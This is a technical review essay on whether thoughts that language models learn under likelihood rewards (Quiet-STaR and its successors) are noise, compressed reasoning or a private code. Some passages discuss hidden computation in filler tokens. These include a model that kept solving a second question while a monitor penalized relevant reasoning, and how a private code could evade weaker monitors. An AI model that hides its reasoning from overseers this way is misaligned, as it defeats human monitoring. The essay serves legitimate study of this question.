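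Another of their measurements supports this. They compared the answer's log-probability after a single thought with the log of its average probability over 32 thoughts, which is higher if different thoughts lead to different predictions. For Llama on MATH, the two figures were −0.79 and −0.68. On NuminaProof, both were −1.1124, so whatever remained of the thoughts made no measurable difference to the prediction.

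The plain probability reward preserved long thoughts on NuminaProof, but only because the model learned almost nothing. Llama's perplexity was 3.62 before and after training. On Alpaca, the same reward shortened thoughts, perhaps because some of the answers are short enough to have a usable probability. Llama's perplexity rose from 3.85 to 4.84.

The average probability reward, which doesn't vanish for long answers, shortened thoughts to 9–15 tokens on both long-answer datasets. So thoughts can collapse without a logarithm in the reward. They became very short under every reward that taught the models to predict long answers better.

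The main short-answer runs also sampled 32 thoughts per question and used a small KL penalty, while the long-answer runs sampled four and used no penalty. The number of thoughts can't explain the collapse, because short-answer runs with four thoughts per question also ended with thoughts hundreds of tokens long. The lack of a KL penalty may have contributed to the collapse.

### Why did the thoughts shrink?

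Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation for why thoughts shrink. They suspected that shorter thoughts initially led to better predictions, so they took 100 questions from a dataset and had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 thoughts for each. On both NuminaProof and MATH, the model tended to assign the correct answer a lower log-probability after longer thoughts than after shorter thoughts about the same question.

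The comparison has to be within each question, because training compares thoughts about the same question. Here is an invented example:

| | Thought length | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 100 | −50 |
| Question A | 200 | −52 |
| Question B | 300 | −40 |
| Question B | 400 | −42 |

Within each question, the shorter thought does better, so training would favor shorter thoughts, even though longer thoughts seem to go with better predictions across all four rows. The NuminaProof results were similar, with a slightly positive correlation overall and a clearly negative one within questions. With plain probability as the reward on MATH, the correlation within questions was slightly positive, which fits the lack of an early dip under that reward.

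The negative correlation may be partly because the model had not yet learned to predict answers after its own thoughts. Before training, it predicted an answer better directly after the question than after a thought. Quiet-STaR's model and the starting model for reinforcement pre-training had the same difficulty.

This could explain why thoughts start to shrink, but not why they recover only when the answers are short. Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider whether long thoughts take more time to train, since it is harder to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. Short thoughts would then have an early advantage that later disappears. But they note that this doesn't explain why the dip on short answers occurred with log-probability and not with plain probability. If this were the cause, they would also have expected penalties for short thoughts to help.

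They also suggest that a model predicting a long answer may have time to reason in its internal activations as it processes the answer's tokens. An answer of a few tokens gives the model little time to do this, so it needs a written thought. They propose testing the idea on answers of intermediate length.

A simpler possibility is that most of a proof is easier to predict from the proof itself than from a thought. The program supplies the true text as it scores each token, so by the tenth line the model has already seen nine correct lines. If a thought makes the first token ten times as likely, it gains 2.30. If it also distracts the model slightly and costs 0.03 on every later token, the total for a 100-token proof is

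2.30 − 99 × 0.03 = −0.67.

For a three-token answer, the same thought would gain 2.24. Thoughts would then be worth keeping for short answers and harmful for long ones, though nobody has measured whether real thoughts affect proofs this way.

### Forcing the model to keep thinking

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to stop the collapse on long answers with a stronger KL penalty. They also tried a length penalty, which subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each token a thought fell short of a minimum of 100, 150, 300 or 500. They chose the amount to cancel the reward the model had gained by shortening its thoughts in the first 40 steps. If the reward had risen by 20 while thoughts shrank by 400 tokens, the penalty would be 0.05 per missing token, and a 50-token thought with a minimum of 150 would reduce the reward by 5.

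Both penalties kept thoughts longer, but the models then predicted the answers less well. This happened with both models and both long-answer datasets.

The length penalty also rewards tokens regardless of what they contain. A row of dots would score as well as an argument of the same length, so the penalty could encourage meaningless text that would otherwise disappear. Kwiatkowski and colleagues print no thoughts from these runs and don't report checking whether the thoughts were readable.

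In another experiment, they had Llama write thoughts about NuminaProof questions, then trained it to predict the answers after those thoughts without training the thoughts themselves. When they applied the likelihood rewards to this model, its thoughts still became shorter but settled at about 100 to 200 tokens. So unfamiliarity with thoughts seems to have caused part of the collapse. But the model predicted answers no better than an ordinarily fine-tuned one, so there is no sign that the longer thoughts helped.

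More training might change this. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which introduced JEPO, reports competitive results on proofs. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, JEPO eventually did better than ordinary fine-tuning on long answers in that paper, after about ten times as much training as they used, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' JEPO runs, thoughts on NuminaProof fell to 34 tokens with Llama and 14 with Qwen.

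### Did similar methods produce garbled or empty thoughts?

*NOVER* (2025) reports both garbled and nearly empty output from the same kind of likelihood training. The method trains Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions with reference answers. It ranks the thoughts about each question by the perplexity of the reference answer and gives higher rewards for lower perplexity.

A simplified version of the training, with only this reward and one for correct formatting, failed in two ways. In "reasoning explosion", the output became overlong and garbled and broke the required format. In "reasoning collapse", the model wrote almost nothing, for example only a keyword naming the question's academic subject. The paper doesn't report how often either failure occurred or show any sample outputs.

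*NOVER* attributes both failures to calculating perplexity with a separate copy of the model being trained. As the trained model changes, the copy's scores become a less reliable guide to which thoughts help the trained model. Updating the copy regularly reduced the problem a lot, but explosions still happened occasionally.

The published formula may also encourage long output. Before calculating perplexity, it divides the answer's average negative log-probability per token by 1 + ln(thought length). Suppose the average is 1.0 after both a 10-token thought and a 1,000-token thought. The perplexities are

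10 tokens: exp(1.0 / 3.30) = 1.35

1,000 tokens: exp(1.0 / 7.91) = 1.13.

The longer thought scores higher even though the answer is equally likely after both. If the simplified version used this formula, the model could raise its reward by padding its thoughts, and garbled padding would work as well as readable padding.

The full method also rewards thoughts that achieve lower perplexity with fewer tokens than other thoughts, and it gives no reward for prediction when the format is wrong. With these changes, *NOVER* reports more than 200,000 training steps without an explosion or collapse. The paper's examples of the trained model's thoughts are readable, including a step-by-step translation into Spanish. During training, the model skipped more intermediate steps and stated facts directly more often, so its thoughts could become more concise without becoming unreadable.

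Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the plain probability reward in a method called VeriFree, described in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. They don't report garbled, repetitive or empty thoughts, but they also don't describe checking for them. They trained Qwen3 base models without a KL penalty. Average responses on MMLU-Pro grew from 618 to 856 tokens for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 825 to 1,241 for the 4-billion model and from 613 to 776 for the 8-billion model. The reasoning examples printed in the paper are fluent, including one that explains how astronomers use pulsating stars to measure distances.

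Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens, so VeriFree avoided the conditions in which thoughts later disappeared. Their results agree with those of Kwiatkowski and colleagues on short answers, but don't show what would happen to VeriFree's thoughts on long ones.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that log-probability rewards could teach a model to give answers that don't follow from its thoughts. In their example, a thought concludes that there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The log-probability reward still trains the model at full strength to answer 6 after that thought. The thought would be readable, but the model would have learned to ignore its conclusion. They present this as a hypothesis and don't test it.

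Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, took precautions against long, redundant thoughts in training for creative writing. Part of their reward counts the steps in a thought that contain a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and make the reference response more likely. A model could exploit a simple count by adding more and more of these steps, so they convert the count n into tanh(n/2), which levels off:

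| Helpful steps | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 1.00 |

The other part ranks each output by how likely it makes the reference response. Jiang, Fan and colleagues argue that the model therefore "cannot simply babble" in its thoughts. But they describe the ranking as a precaution and don't report any babbling without it. When they removed the ranking, a creative-writing score fell from 72.89 to 68.56. They say this suggests the model may overthink superficially, but they don't print its thoughts or give their lengths.

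Their model also had little opportunity to develop strange thoughts, because it first learned from 20,000 readable examples and then had only 26 steps of reinforcement learning, with a small KL penalty.

### What a vanishing thought implies

Kwiatkowski and colleagues' log-probability reward doesn't penalize length. If thoughts had no effect on the prediction, long and short ones would get the same reward, so the reward wouldn't favor shortening them. The collapse therefore suggests that longer thoughts were making predictions worse, at least early in training. A model whose thoughts can vary in length can avoid this harm by writing less, so the reward can remove a thought without first making it garbled.

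Quiet-STaR's model can't shorten or skip its thoughts, because they have a fixed length. If it could, it might leave out some of the thoughts that are now garbled. Researchers could test this by letting the model end its own thoughts and checking whether the garbled ones disappear first. Fast Quiet-STaR doesn't answer the question, because the researchers decided when to shorten and remove the thoughts.

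Thoughts don't always disappear when a model can end them early. RLP's model could also do this, yet the printed example of its thoughts runs to several sentences. RLP's reward covers only one token, and it isn't combined with the extra training on the true answer that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used. Either difference might matter.

Empty thoughts also make it harder to measure how common unreadable ones are. If a model writes 950 empty thoughts, 45 readable ones and 5 garbled ones, the garbled share is 0.5% of all thoughts but 10% of those with any text. Average length doesn't show how many thoughts are empty either. Llama's thoughts under JEPO averaged 34 tokens, which could mean that nearly all were very short, or that about 6% kept their original length and the rest were empty.

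Readers can see that a garbled thought is hard to follow, and researchers can edit it to see whether the words matter, which they can't do with an empty thought. If the model has moved its reasoning into its internal activations, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest may happen with long answers, researchers would have to look for it there or in the answer.

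## Are the unreadable thoughts just noise?

Replacing a trained Quiet-STaR model's thoughts with other text and measuring how its predictions change would settle whether the thoughts are just noise, but nobody appears to have published that test. The existing evidence counts against the possibility that the thoughts have no effect at all. It leaves open the possibility that they help, but that other tokens in their place would help just as much.

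Let p(y | c) be the probability the model assigns to the true text y after a context c, and p(y | c, t) the probability after it has also written a thought t. In the first version, the two are equal for every thought. In the second, the thought raises the probability, but so would any other text of the same length. The extra tokens might let the network do more computation. Training with thoughts might also have improved the model's parameters, so it predicts better even without a thought.

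### Do the thoughts have any effect?

Zelikman and colleagues trained their model only on web text and then tested it on questions, which it had to answer directly, without visible steps. With thoughts and training on OpenWebMath, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. They scored CommonsenseQA by comparing the probabilities of the five answer letters, so random guessing would score 20%. After training on C4, which is less technical, the model improved less, to 8.1% and 42.6%.

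Some of this gain could have come from the extra training text, since OpenWebMath is full of mathematics. Zelikman and colleagues therefore also trained Mistral 7B on the same text without thoughts. The models with thoughts did better, so the text probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the models being compared have different parameters, so the comparison can't show whether the thoughts still had any effect at test time. Testing the Quiet-STaR model with its thoughts switched off would have shown that.

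Accuracy also rose with the length of the thoughts. *Fast Quiet-STaR* reports the same result from its own Quiet-STaR runs. With the reward covering four tokens in both cases, going from 8 to 12 thought tokens raised Mistral's average on four tests from 34.5% to 37.7%, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 49.3% to 52.8%. If thoughts had no effect, their length shouldn't matter. But the second version of the noise reading also predicts this rise, because a longer thought provides more computation whatever its content.

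The most direct evidence is the token-by-token comparison described earlier. Thoughts barely affected most tokens but made a few difficult ones much easier to predict, so the average improvement was small.

An easy token has little room to improve. If the model already gives it a probability of 0.9, even a perfect thought can add only ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 to its log-probability, whereas a token at 0.01 can gain up to 4.6. Random disturbance could also produce some of the gain on hard tokens. Suppose one true token has a probability of 0.1 without a thought and 0.4 with one, while another goes from 0.4 to 0.1. The average change in log-probability is zero, but the token that looked hard has improved. Zelikman and colleagues could rule this out by using a separate model to decide which tokens are hard, as Dong and colleagues did for reinforcement pre-training.

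The first version may therefore be true of most thoughts but not all. It was apparently true of every thought in the run without a mixing head, where the model learned to ignore them. In the final design, a garbled thought before an easy word is probably noise in the strictest sense, but one before the name of a theorem may not be.

### Can meaningless tokens help?

Before Quiet-STaR, *Think before you speak* (2023) tested whether a model could benefit from extra tokens with no meaning. Goyal, Ji and colleagues added a special pause token to the vocabulary and ignored the model's predictions until it had processed the last pause. They pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of C4. For some models, they inserted pauses at random positions in the pretraining text, numbering 10% of the sequence length. They then fine-tuned each model on nine tasks, with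 0, 10 or 50 pauses before the answer.

The scores below are percentages for the larger model, with whichever number of pauses worked better. SQuAD questions are about a passage that the model can read.

| Task | No pauses | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in pretraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| SQuAD | 36.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |

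The larger model improved on eight of the nine tasks when pauses were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mixed results, and adding 10 or 50 periods to an ordinary model at test time gave no gain. So meaningless tokens can help, but these models had to learn to use them, preferably from early in training.

Zelikman and colleagues compare their results with the middle column because their model was also pretrained without pauses. Quiet-STaR gained 10.9 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and 5.0 on GSM8K, while pauses gained 1.9 points on CommonsenseQA and lost 0.6 on GSM8K. They take this as evidence that generating several tokens of reasoning works better than pausing.

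The comparison is suggestive, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the words. Quiet-STaR used a 7-billion-parameter model, while Goyal and colleagues used one with 1 billion. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned on each task, while Quiet-STaR trained only on web text. They also counted a CommonsenseQA answer as correct only if the model wrote it exactly, while Quiet-STaR compared the probabilities of the options. Their fine-tuned model paused once, before the answer, while Quiet-STaR's model generates a thought after every token, including those in the question. The 1.9-point gain from pauses is also smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was nearly 3 points.

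Zelikman and colleagues also say that more pauses harmed performance on most tasks. Increasing the number of pauses from 10 to 50 in fine-tuning lowered five of the nine scores, but none by more than 0.4 points, and it raised the SQuAD score by 3.6 points. A controlled test would train Mistral 7B on the same web text with the same number of extra tokens after each word, using generated thoughts in one run and pauses in the other.

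Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose a task where extra computation should matter. In their 3SUM problem, a model reads a list of short digit sequences and decides whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. They trained a 34-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 10 million examples. With 12 sequences in the list, it answered 100% of problems correctly when a row of dots came before the answer. Without intermediate tokens, it answered 66% correctly, close to chance, even after five times as many training steps. In a simpler problem about pairs, filler that repeated the input with dots in between raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, nearly as high as the 95.1% with written steps.

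The model learned to use the dots when half its training examples contained written solutions whose steps could all be computed at the same time. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, its accuracy stayed near 71% on a slightly longer version of the problem. Written solutions in which each step depended on the last didn't teach it to use the dots either. Quiet-STaR gives its model no worked solutions, so these results make it less likely that its model learned an elaborate hidden computation in 100 training steps.

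### Newer models and filler

At the time, Pfau and colleagues could cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but the strongest models now benefit from it. *Reading Between the Dots* and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) report gains in models that had no special training with filler. Both sets of experiments put worked examples containing filler in the prompt. The first three rows below come from *Reading Between the Dots* and the others from Baherwani and colleagues.

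| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Add a number to a recalled fact | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Solve a system of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | Solve a system of equations | 18% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic with several steps | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiply four-digit numbers | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Multiply four-digit numbers | 69.6% | 69.2% |

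These models are far larger than Mistral 7B. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that smaller open models can also gain from filler on multiple-choice questions, although the best token and the best number of tokens vary by model. Mistral may therefore benefit from the mere presence of a thought.

*Reading Between the Dots* tested what happens during filler by running a model on two similar questions and replacing its stored internal states at the dots in one run with those from the other. The visible text stayed the same, but on the equations the model changed its answer 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases it gave the other question's answer. The dots' internal states therefore held information about the particular question. If a garbled thought worked like this, its words would be noise, but the computation at those positions would still affect the model's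 output.

Filler can apparently help in other ways too. In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from using the question, so the model couldn't have used those tokens to work on the problem. The model, which was open-weight, still multiplied better with filler. The researchers suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or shift the positions of later tokens.

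Even meaningless tokens aren't interchangeable. DeepSeek V3 gained about 10 points less from scrambled counting or alphabet sequences than from ordered ones. Qwen3.5-397B did slightly better at multiplication after Fibonacci numbers, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero after lists of animals or fruits because it stopped answering in the required format. The claim that any tokens would work is therefore too strong, but one can defend the claim that a thought's words carry no information about the text the model has to predict.

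Training can also change filler without making it more useful. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B on multiplication, starting with examples of many kinds of filler. After around 30 steps, the model had settled on the NATO alphabet, colors and fruits, but it did almost no better with filler than without it. If the same happens to thoughts, a stable or distinctive style of garbling wouldn't show that the garbled words help the model.

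What meaningless tokens can do is limited in theory. Goyal and colleagues point out that pauses let the network do more computation in parallel but don't lengthen the chain of steps that depend on one another. In a written thought, the network chooses each token and reads it back in at the first layer. A 12-token thought in a 32-layer model can therefore support a chain of roughly 12 × 32 = 384 layer operations, compared with 32 for a single prediction. But the steps are linked only through the choice of tokens, so the model loses this advantage if that choice carries no useful information.

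*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives the example of an idealized transformer that has to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The number of tokens it needs is proportional to the string's length if it can write down intermediate results, but grows faster than any polynomial if it can write only dots. A thought that solved such a problem efficiently couldn't consist of noise. But predicting most words on a web page probably doesn't require a calculation like this, so the theorem doesn't rule out that Quiet-STaR's short thoughts are noise.

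### What happened when the thoughts were removed?

*Fast Quiet-STaR* offers the best evidence that training with thoughts can help a model that no longer writes any. The researchers trained ordinary Quiet-STaR with 16 thought tokens for 100 steps, then 12 tokens for 50 steps and 8 for another 50, and removed the thoughts in a final stage. The reward covered eight future tokens in the first stage and four in the next two. The averages below also include PIQA and SIQA, which test common sense about physical and social situations.

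| Stage | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, CommonsenseQA | Mistral, average of four tests | Qwen2.5, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.9% | 35.4% | 32.0% | 48.7% |
| 16 thought tokens | 9.8% | 45.3% | 39.2% | 57.5% |
| 12 thought tokens | 10.0% | 50.7% | 43.1% | 55.1% |
| 8 thought tokens | 9.8% | 49.0% | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| No thoughts | 9.6% | 49.2% | 41.0% | 54.4% |

Without thoughts, Mistral kept 9.0 of the 9.7 points it had gained by the 8-token stage. Qwen scored slightly higher without thoughts than with 8-token thoughts, but lower than with 16-token thoughts. Since the final models write no thoughts, their advantage over the original models must come from their parameters rather than from the words of a thought or the extra computation.

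Extra computation at test time is also a poor explanation for the gains in the middle stages. A Mistral model trained directly with 8 thought tokens averaged 34.5%, while one whose thoughts were shortened to 8 tokens in stages averaged 41.7%, even though both write thoughts of the same length. The second model had trained for longer, but ordinary Quiet-STaR got worse on GSM8K when training continued past about 100 steps, so longer training alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A model trained in the reverse order, starting with 8 tokens and ending with 16, also did worse than the one shortened to 8.

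The words may still have mattered, because the model without thoughts is a different model from the one that wrote them, and its parameters may have learned to do what the thoughts used to do. In the earlier example, the model writes "the capital of France is Paris" before it describes the climate. With enough practice, it might learn to connect France's capital to the climate directly, and it would then no longer need the sentence that had once been useful.

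One result favors absorption. The researchers also tried going straight from 16 thought tokens to none, and that Mistral model averaged 35.8%, losing nearly half of the 7.2 points gained with 16 tokens. (The paper prints 38.1%, but the four scores and the stated gap of 5.2 points both give 35.8%.) If the 16-token thoughts had no effect at test time, removing them should have lowered the score only slightly, unless the final stage of training itself lowered it.

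The published description of that final stage makes absorption harder to understand. For each true token, the reward is the loss of the 8-token model after thinking minus the loss of the model without thoughts. Suppose the first model gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.2. The reward is

−ln(0.5) − (−ln(0.2)) = 0.69 − 1.61 = −0.92.

The update changes the true token's log-probability in the direction of the reward, so a negative reward makes the token less likely. According to the formula, training would discourage the right prediction where thinking had helped. If the program discards negative rewards, as Quiet-STaR does, the model would learn nothing from those tokens. The code may differ from the formula, but the published method doesn't clearly transfer the benefit of a thought into the parameters.

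*Fast Quiet-STaR* also lacks a model trained on OpenWebMath for the same number of steps without thoughts, so some of its gains may come from training on the text. There is partial evidence against this, since the researchers got a worse result when they started the final stage from the original Mistral than from either model that had trained with thoughts.

Two more experiments would help distinguish the explanations. The researchers could test the 8-token model without its thoughts before the final stage. If it still averaged about 41%, the thoughts were already making no difference at test time. If its average fell toward 32% and recovered during the final stage, absorption would be more likely. They could also repeat all the training stages with random tokens in place of thoughts. If the final model did equally well, the words hadn't mattered during training either.

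### How to test whether the words matter

A direct test would keep one trained model fixed and change only its thoughts. At each of many positions, researchers would record the log-probability of the true text after the model's own thought, and again after several replacements of equal length:

- a thought that the same model wrote in another context
- the model's own thought with its tokens in random order
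- tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary

They would also record the model's prediction without a thought. Suppose the average log-probability is −2.00 without a thought, −1.80 after the model's own thought and −1.92 after a thought written for another context. Of the total benefit of 0.20, the thought from another context provides 0.08, and the remaining 0.12 depends on the content of the model's own thought.

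| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model's own thought is no better than none | The thoughts have no effect at test time |
| The own thought helps, and every replacement helps as much | The thoughts help through extra computation and their words are noise |
| Swapped thoughts help as much, but random tokens don't | The model needs text that looks like a thought, whatever it is about |
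| Shuffled thoughts help as much, but swapped ones don't | Individual words help, but their order doesn't |
| Swapped and shuffled thoughts both help less | Both the words and their order matter |

The fourth result would fit the suspicion that the magnesium thought helped mainly because it contained "forms" just before "formed". The fifth would be evidence that the thoughts aren't just noise, but it wouldn't show whether their words have their ordinary meaning.

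Researchers would have to run the comparison separately for garbled thoughts, because otherwise a few clear thoughts could account for the whole benefit. They should also choose positions without looking at how much the original thought helped, since a thought selected because it did well will usually look better than its replacement, partly by luck.

Random tokens are the least reliable replacement for a thought because they can hurt a prediction merely by being unfamiliar, as scrambled filler seems to do. A thought taken from other text avoids this, but one about baking might skew predictions in a passage about chemistry. Swapping thoughts between nearby positions in the same document, and trying several at each position, would reduce this problem. In Quiet-STaR, a replacement could also change the weight that the mixing head gives to the thought. Researchers could run the test once with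 that weight held at its original value and again with it free to change.

Swapping in a thought's words from another context wouldn't detect the kind of computation that *Reading Between the Dots* found, because the network processes the words afresh and can use their positions to work on the new text. Researchers could instead transplant the internal states from the old context. If swapping the words didn't hurt performance but swapping the states did, the model would be using the thought as filler, computing at its positions without relying on its words.

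### The closest existing tests

Baherwani and colleagues ran one replacement test on a trained model, though with a different reward. They trained Qwen3-235B to reason about two GSM8K questions in turn and rewarded it for answering the second. A monitor penalized the model if its reasoning about the first question contained anything relevant to the second. The trained model answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Deleting its reasoning about the first question lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored accuracy completely. Accuracy depended on having something in that position, whatever it was, so a test that only deleted the reasoning would have wrongly suggested that its content mattered.

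Other researchers have trained models on reasoning swapped between problems. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), transformers learned to plan routes from examples that included search steps. Accuracy fell when a small share of the examples had steps from a different problem, but a model trained only on such examples matched or even beat one trained on the correct steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) applies a similar design to grade-school mathematics, where the model trained on swapped steps fell sharply behind as the problems needed more operations. Irrelevant text may thus be an adequate substitute for reasoning on some tasks but a poor one when the answer depends on a longer calculation. Neither experiment changes the thoughts of a model that has already been trained, so neither shows whether a model that learned from its own thoughts depends on their words.

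*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work to Quiet-STaR. The researchers used a likelihood reward to train models to write a thought before predicting the next part of a Wikipedia article. In their main version, the model predicts from the thought alone, without seeing the earlier text. They then damaged the thoughts by deleting parts, replacing characters or cutting them short, and compared how much the log-probability fell in this model and in one that could also see the earlier text. Deletion lowered it by 0.93 more in the model that saw only the thought, and character replacement by 0.90 more.

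Those words clearly matter, but they have to, because the thought is by design the model's only source of information about the article. Quiet-STaR's model can always use the original text. Its nearest equivalent is the comparison model, and a difference between the two models doesn't show how much that one relied on its thoughts. Viteri and colleagues also damaged the thoughts instead of swapping them for intact ones, so part of the loss could come from unfamiliar text. Others could run the swap on the released Quiet-STaR model without training a new one.

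## Are they compressed reasoning or a private code?

No paper on Quiet-STaR or its successors has demonstrated a private code, and their claims about compressed thoughts are based mostly on description. The words of a thought would keep their ordinary meaning in compressed reasoning but not in a private code. Researchers can test for this by rewording a thought or giving it to another model.

### Rewording and transfer

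In the earlier example, rewriting "Par. riv = Seine" as a full sentence should preserve its benefit, and another model that knows some geography should benefit from either version. But if "copper lid" had become a private signal for French rivers, rewording it as "a cover made of copper" would probably remove the signal, and a model that had never learned the signal would gain nothing from it.

| Reading | Effect of rewording the thought | Effect on another model |
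|---|---|---|
| Compression | Most of the benefit remains | Helps more than an unrelated thought |
| Encoding | The benefit disappears | Helps no more than an unrelated thought |
| Noise | No change | Helps no more than an unrelated thought |

Researchers can't distinguish a code from noise with the transfer test alone, so they would need both tests. They would also have to separate the benefit of a thought's content from the benefit of having any text there. In the earlier replacement-test example, the average log-probability of the true text was −1.92 after an unrelated thought and −1.80 after the model's own, so the content raised it by 0.12. If the figure after a reworded thought were −1.83, rewording would have preserved 0.09 of that 0.12, or three quarters. A reworded thought is often longer than the original, so the unrelated text should be as long as the reworded thought.

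The papers on Quiet-STaR, Fast Quiet-STaR, reinforcement pre-training and RLP report neither a transfer test nor a rewording test. Viteri and colleagues ran only a transfer test, on their own models.

### Why a failed test doesn't prove a code

An odd thought may simply confuse the second model, which, like Quiet-STaR's model at the start of training, isn't used to text interrupted by thoughts. Suppose it gives the true text these average log-probabilities:

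| What the second model reads | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| No thought | −2.30 |
| An unrelated thought | −2.45 |
| The first model's thought | −2.35 |

The second model predicts better with this thought than with an unrelated one, by 0.10, so it got something useful from the content. But it predicts better still with no thought at all, so the interruption hurt its predictions more than the content helped.

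The second model may also know too little to use the thoughts. A thought that names the right theorem won't help a model that has never learned the theorem. As a control, researchers could give the second model clear hints written by people, with the same length and positions as the thoughts. If those hints don't help either, the model is unsuitable for the test.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue for assessing reasoning models partly by how their reasoning affects weaker models. One reason is that a weaker model may have to read a stronger one's reasoning to monitor it for safety. The cause of a failure hardly matters for monitoring, because a monitor that can't follow the text is equally ineffective whether the text is a code or a difficult proof. But deciding whether the reasoning is compressed or encoded requires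 knowing why the weaker model can't follow it.

To reword a thought faithfully, a paraphraser must first decide what it means, which is difficult for a thought like "1 1/" in *Fast Quiet-STaR*. A wrong guess will remove the thought's benefit even if the original was an ordinary abbreviation. If the paraphraser sees the document, it might instead add its own reasoning, and the reworded thought would then help for reasons unrelated to the original.

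Inserting the suspected signal where the model had not written it would provide better evidence for a code. If "copper lid" signals French rivers, placing it in a thought after "The boat drifted down the" should make "Seine", "Loire" and "Rhône" more probable. The same words should not have this effect in the original Mistral, which had not been trained to write thoughts. If the signal passed this test in many contexts, it would be hard to explain as confusion.

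### Has anyone measured compression?

Quiet-STaR's near-continuations partly fit the compression reading. In the set-theory example from Zelikman and colleagues, the thought contains "more difficult" and the document continues with "trickiest". The words clearly have their ordinary meaning, so changing "more difficult" to "harder" should preserve most of the benefit, and another model should be able to use the hint. But nothing suggests that the thought is a shortened argument. It gives a likely continuation without the reasons, if the model had any.

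*Fast Quiet-STaR* emphasizes compression more. It describes its training as leading the model from detailed thoughts to concise, abstract ones, and it cites earlier work in which language models learned to skip steps without losing accuracy. The thoughts did become shorter, because the researchers cut the token budget in stages. They measured accuracy at each length but didn't check whether an 8-token thought held the same content as a 16-token one.

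The best example of compressed reasoning is the thought "2 + 1", which the model wrote after "Answer:" in the problem about the robe. A reader can expand it to "two bolts of blue fiber plus one bolt of white fiber", which gives the correct total of 3. The numbers and the plus sign keep their usual meanings, and only the explanation is missing.

The thought "1 bolt. How", from the same problem, combines a result with a guess at the upcoming text. The model wrote it after the word "fiber". "1 bolt" is the correct amount of white fiber, and "How" is the next word of the problem. Even a thought this short can need more than one label.

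Two good examples out of three that the researchers picked can't establish that the model generally compresses its reasoning. Accuracy can't establish it either, since the final model scored almost as well without thoughts. The researchers describe removing the thoughts as compressing the explicit thinking into the model's internal representations, but they don't examine those representations.

A simple measure would be the benefit per token. If a 16-token thought raises the log-probability of the true text by 0.20 and an 8-token thought raises it by 0.18, the benefit per token rises from 0.0125 to 0.0225. This would be consistent with compression, but the model could get the same result by dropping eight useless tokens and keeping the rest unchanged. To tell these apart, raters could list the facts and steps in thoughts of both lengths. Compression would put more of them into each token,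 while trimming would remove only words that stated none.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues use the word "compress" in a different sense. They write that RLP's thoughts "successfully compress information to better predict ordinary text", and their evidence is the trained model's lower perplexity. Perplexity is directly related to compression, because a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if a model gives that token probability p. Better predictions therefore make smaller files. On Wikitext-103, the reported cross-entropy fell from 1.77 to 1.50, or from about 2.55 to 2.16 bits per token.

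Perplexity here measures how well the model compresses the Wikipedia articles. The model could compress them just as well with thoughts that were long-winded or full of private signals, because perplexity is calculated only from the probabilities of the articles' own tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't specify whether the model wrote thoughts while they measured its perplexity. The thought they print about the ornament competition is in complete sentences and includes advice about tone, so it isn't compressed in a way that would make it hard to read.

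The thoughts in *NOVER*, which skipped more steps as training went on, come closer to compressed reasoning, but they stayed readable.

### How a private code could develop

Quiet-STaR's joint training could, in principle, turn an odd phrase into a signal. Suppose that a formula comes next at 10% of positions. The model happens to write the string "1 --" in 2% of its thoughts before formulas and in 1% of its thoughts before other text. The probability of a formula after this string is then

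(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.18.

The likelihood loss can train the model to assign formulas a higher probability after "1 --". When a formula does follow, the string then raises its log-probability by ln(0.18/0.10) = 0.59. REINFORCE makes "1 --" more common before formulas, so the string becomes a more reliable sign that one is coming, and the likelihood loss strengthens the model's response to it. Both steps can happen even if the string means nothing in English.

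The string "1 --" can help only if it reflects something that the direct prediction misses. For example, the network might use a cue for a formula when it generates the thought but not when it predicts the text directly. If the direct prediction already fully uses the cue, the string adds nothing and gets no reward.

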